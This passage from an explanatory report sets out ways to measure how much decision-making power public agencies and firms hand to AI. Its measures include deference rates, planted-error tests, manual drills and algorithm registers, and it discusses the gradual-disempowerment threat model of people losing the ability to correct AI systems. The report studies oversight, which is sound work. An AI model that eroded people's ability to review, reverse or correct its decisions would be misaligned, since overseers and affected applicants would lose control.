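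Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure. In the appeals example, every decisive coalition already includes at least one official, so requiring one person would change nothing. Requiring two officials to agree would be stricter, but the system would still determine the outcome if two officials always deferred to it.

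Such a threshold therefore needs evidence of how people behave. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI system has authority over. Boudreaux and Moon are developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

### Measures for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose larger-scale measures. For the economy, they would track AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that AI creates. For the state, they suggest the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand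 it.

Nobody appears to regularly publish the figures on corporate decisions or unsupervised spending. Business surveys measure whether firms use AI, and Sharma and colleagues study its effects on individual users, not on institutions. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is meant to gather indicators of AI's influence on society, but it depends on what firms and governments disclose.

Both figures also need careful definitions. Boards of directors approve a company's largest decisions, such as a merger, so formally AI makes none of them. A survey could instead ask who proposed the options and whether the board seriously considered any that AI had not suggested.

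Unsupervised spending is easier to measure. If a retailer lets AI agents place orders of up to $500 without approval, and the agents place 20,000 orders averaging $150, they spend $3 million unsupervised. The retailer's purchasing records would show this if they included who approved each order. But retailers have for decades used simple programs to reorder stock, so a survey would have to state whether those count as AI.

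### What registers of algorithms record

Some governments publish details of the software they use in decisions. British departments must describe, in a register, tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The register contained 125 records by April 2026, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*. Departments had covered all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, but the commitment to do so did not extend to their attached public bodies.

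Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), agencies explain how a tool fits into a decision, what people decide and review, how often the agency uses the tool and how someone can appeal. These are the right topics, but most of the answers are descriptions. In an early version, the *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, the entry for human decisions is a text field, so an agency can write that an official reviews each case and give no numbers.

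The guidance includes a fictional record for a council whose software recommends a school for each of about 3,000 children a year. Officers check the results and can override them. The council reports the number of overrides and successful appeals, but in the section on the model's performance, where agencies choose which figures to report. The software saves five employees four weeks' work each, or 20 working weeks a year. That is less than half of one post, so the council's headcount would hardly change when software began to propose every child's school.

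The Government Digital Service launched a new version of the standard in May 2025, and in March 2026 it evaluated whether the records improve public understanding and trust. Whether the records show who decides is a separate question. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) record *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* covers a tool that helps staff match medical conditions on claims for a sickness and disability benefit. The department told The Independent that a caseworker always makes the decision on an award. But according to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, the department's own risk assessment includes the risk that staff might simply accept the tool's suggestion. The share of suggested matches that staff change would be a first indication of whether they do.

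Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports DWP figures for another tool, a model that flags requests for benefit advances. Over three years, staff reviewed and rejected about 7,000 of the requests it flagged. The figures don't include how many flagged requests staff approved. The rejection rate would be 99% if they approved 70 but 10% if they approved 63,000, and at 10% they would clearly not just be following the model.

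Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that DWP caseworkers get a randomised mix of cases with high and low risk scores. Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and the law, concludes that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of the caseworkers' reviews. The mix supports this conclusion if caseworkers cannot tell which cases have high scores. The score could still affect which cases they review. A register entry could describe both points in a few sentences.

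The Dutch register also calls for agencies to describe human intervention in words. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses and classify a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. This classification comes closer to recording who decides, but it applies to the tool as a whole and does not count decisions.

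A duty to publish does not guarantee useful information. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, reports that many agencies fail to make these statements easy to find or informative.

### A one-page sheet for one agency

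The table below shows what a benefits office could publish instead. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 60 | 60 | Payroll |
| Decisions issued | 150,000 | 200,000 | Case records |
| Human minutes per decision | 40 | 30 | 6 million working minutes ÷ decisions |
| Share closed without human assessment | 40% | 55% | Case records |
| Deference rate | 50% | 70% | Random sample with the recommendation hidden |
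| Planted errors that staff caught | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | Seeded-error test |
| Reversibility: share of cases staff could decide by hand | 50% | 25% | Manual drill |

Headcount does not show a change, and employees might not have noticed one either, because they assessed 90,000 cases in each year. The software closed all 50,000 additional cases. In the drill, 45 employees met the required standard in Year 1, at 60 minutes a case, and 36 met it in Year 2, at 72 minutes. Those employees could therefore have decided 75,000 cases by hand in Year 1 and 50,000 in Year 2.

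Two of the rows combine naturally:

human share of disputed outcomes = (1 − share closed without assessment) × (1 − deference rate).

A disputed outcome is one on which an official, working alone, would disagree with the system. The formula gives the share of disputed outcomes in which the official's answer would prevail. This share was 30% in Year 1 (0.60 × 0.50) and about 14% in Year 2 (0.45 × 0.30), so people's influence fell by more than half. The formula assumes that officials would disagree with the system as often in the cases they never see as in those they do, and it leaves out appeals.

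Averaging everything on the sheet into one score would be a mistake, because a good result in one row could cancel out a bad one in another. Sienicki and Sienicki place human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they treat a low value only as a description of the present. On the sheet, the human share of disputed outcomes describes the present, while the drill shows part of what staff would need to recover. An office with a low human share but steady drill results is in a different position from one where both are falling.

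When a test has just 50 planted errors, a fall from 35 caught to 25 is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.04). The office should investigate such a fall, but another year's test would show more reliably whether reviewers had become less careful.

### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

The sheet counts every decision equally, which can be misleading. Suppose the office handles renewals of a travel pass worth $50 and disability claims worth $5,000. The next table shows two versions of Year 2 in which software closes the same total number of cases without human assessment.

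| | Year 1 | Year 2, version A | Year 2, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass renewals closed without assessment | 50,000 of 130,000 | 110,000 of 180,000 | 95,000 of 180,000 |
| Disability claims closed without assessment | 10,000 of 20,000 | 0 of 20,000 | 15,000 of 20,000 |
| Share of all decisions | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Share of the money at stake | 49% | 5% | 73% |

In version A, the office has given the disability claims back to officials and automated the passes. The unweighted figure suggests that people are losing control, but when decisions are weighted by value, people have gained a great deal of it. In version B, the unweighted figure understates the loss.

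Money is a convenient weight because the office already records it. However, $50 matters more to someone with no other income, and some harms have no obvious price. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a broader formula:

control = decisions per year × average impact × reach × share that takes effect without substantive reversal.

Reach is the number of cases or places in which a decision takes effect. Suppose software closes 110,000 cases, each with an impact of 1 and a reach of 1, and people reverse a tenth of the results. The software scores 99,000. The office's director changes the eligibility rules twice. Each change affects 100,000 cases with an impact of 1, and nobody reverses either, so the director scores 200,000. If every decision counted equally, the director would account for only two of more than 110,000, but under the formula the director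 has about twice as much control as the software. The director would get the same score even if an AI system had drafted the rule changes and the director had signed them unread.

The formula is theoretical, and Shu and Wei have no data on actual organisations. There is also no agreed unit of impact that would show how many late payments are as bad as one lost home. But they also suggest keeping AI from making decisions that are very hard to reverse, which an agency could do without agreeing on weights. An office could list such decisions, such as those that would lead to an eviction, and report separately who makes them.

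Shu and Wei point out that small risks add up when a system makes many decisions. If each of 110,000 decisions in a year had a one in 100,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm would be about 67%, provided the risks were independent. The same arithmetic applies to officials, so it is a reason to review irreversible decisions carefully, whoever makes them.

### What counts as one decision

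The human share of decisions depends on whether a claim counts as one decision or several. Suppose software checks an applicant's income, calculates the amount and sets the payment date, while an official judges only whether the applicant is disabled. The human share is 25% if the office counts each of these steps as a decision, but 100% if it counts whole claims, because an official has helped assess every claim.

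An office could improve its figures just by changing how it defines a decision, so it should choose a definition in advance and keep to it. A workable definition is to count one decision for each outcome that grants, refuses or changes someone's benefit. Choices that affect many cases, such as a new income limit, belong in the log of rule changes.

### Gaming and cost

Staff and managers may change their behaviour once the figures affect budgets or careers. If an office sets a target of overriding 5% of recommendations, reviewers can meet it by changing trivial details. Managers can plant obvious errors, or hold the drill on a day when the most experienced officials are at work. An outside auditor should therefore choose the planted errors, the samples and the date of the drill.

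Using several measures also makes the indicator harder to game. Reviewers could lower their deference rate by overriding recommendations at random, but experienced officials who re-decided a sample of the cases would notice the extra mistakes.

The tests cost less than one might expect in an office of 60 people. The estimates below are also invented.

| Task in one year | Working minutes |
|---|---|
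| Deciding 2,000 cases without the recommendation, at 20 extra minutes each | 40,000 |
| Deciding 500 closed cases again, at 60 minutes each | 30,000 |
| A one-day drill for 20 employees | 9,000 |
| Preparing 50 planted errors | 3,000 |
| Total | 82,000 |

The tests would take about four-fifths of one employee's working year, or 1.4% of the office's total staff time. This is far more than the three to five hours that most British teams need to write a register entry once they have the information. Small offices would have more difficulty, because the sample needed for a given precision depends little on office size. In an office with five employees, the same tests would take 16% of staff time. Small offices that use the same software could share the work and publish joint results.

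### Useful delegation and loss of influence

Most of the figures on the sheet can get worse when an agency delegates sensibly, for example to a system more accurate than its reviewers. An office should therefore not simply aim to keep its human share high.

One alternative is to measure what people can achieve instead of who decides. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. By this definition, an applicant who receives the right benefit in a day instead of three months has gained power, even if no official saw the claim. But the paper does not investigate how much individuals can influence other people's capability to attain goals. Officials, managers and voters have this influence over an institution, and an applicant may depend on it when the system makes a mistake.

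An office needs to know both whether applicants get better decisions and whether people can still correct the system. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 96% while the human share of disputed outcomes falls to 14%. The delegation looks useful if the office has changed the system's rules twice after finding errors and staff can still decide half of the cases by hand in a drill. If nobody has been able to change the rules and the drill result has fallen to 25%, applicants are better off for now, but they depend on a system the office may be unable to correct.

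### How quickly organisations will delegate

Such an indicator becomes more urgent the faster organisations delegate their decisions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of this transformation more than the technology will. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

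Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens to institutions that no longer need people to run them. The two positions are compatible on speed, because gradual disempowerment can take decades. They differ mainly on whether institutions will notice and correct a harmful loss of influence.

The cases in earlier sections give each side some support. Decisions on Dutch student grants took about twenty years to move to a computer, which fits the view that organisations change slowly. But the slow pace did not lead politicians to debate the overall result. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which suggests an organisation built around AI can delegate much faster than a public agency.

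Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers by AI agents. If the gap persists, organisations have a good reason to leave open-ended decisions to people. But people may defer to AI on such decisions anyway, as the specialists in Anthropic's trial did.

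Kapoor and colleagues criticise efforts to preserve existing procedures for their own sake. They want to reform procedures that hold back the benefits of AI, such as the slow testing of new drugs. A compulsory human review can also hold them back. Seeded-error tests could help an agency decide which reviews to keep. If reviewers catch two of 50 planted errors, the review delays applicants and protects few of them, but if they catch 40, removing the review would let many more mistakes through.

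If institutions adapt well, the share of high-stakes decisions made by people should level off, and agencies should restore human control where they find serious errors. If the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is right, that share should keep falling even after well-known failures, while returning decisions to people becomes slower and more expensive. Telling which is happening would take several years of figures from many agencies.
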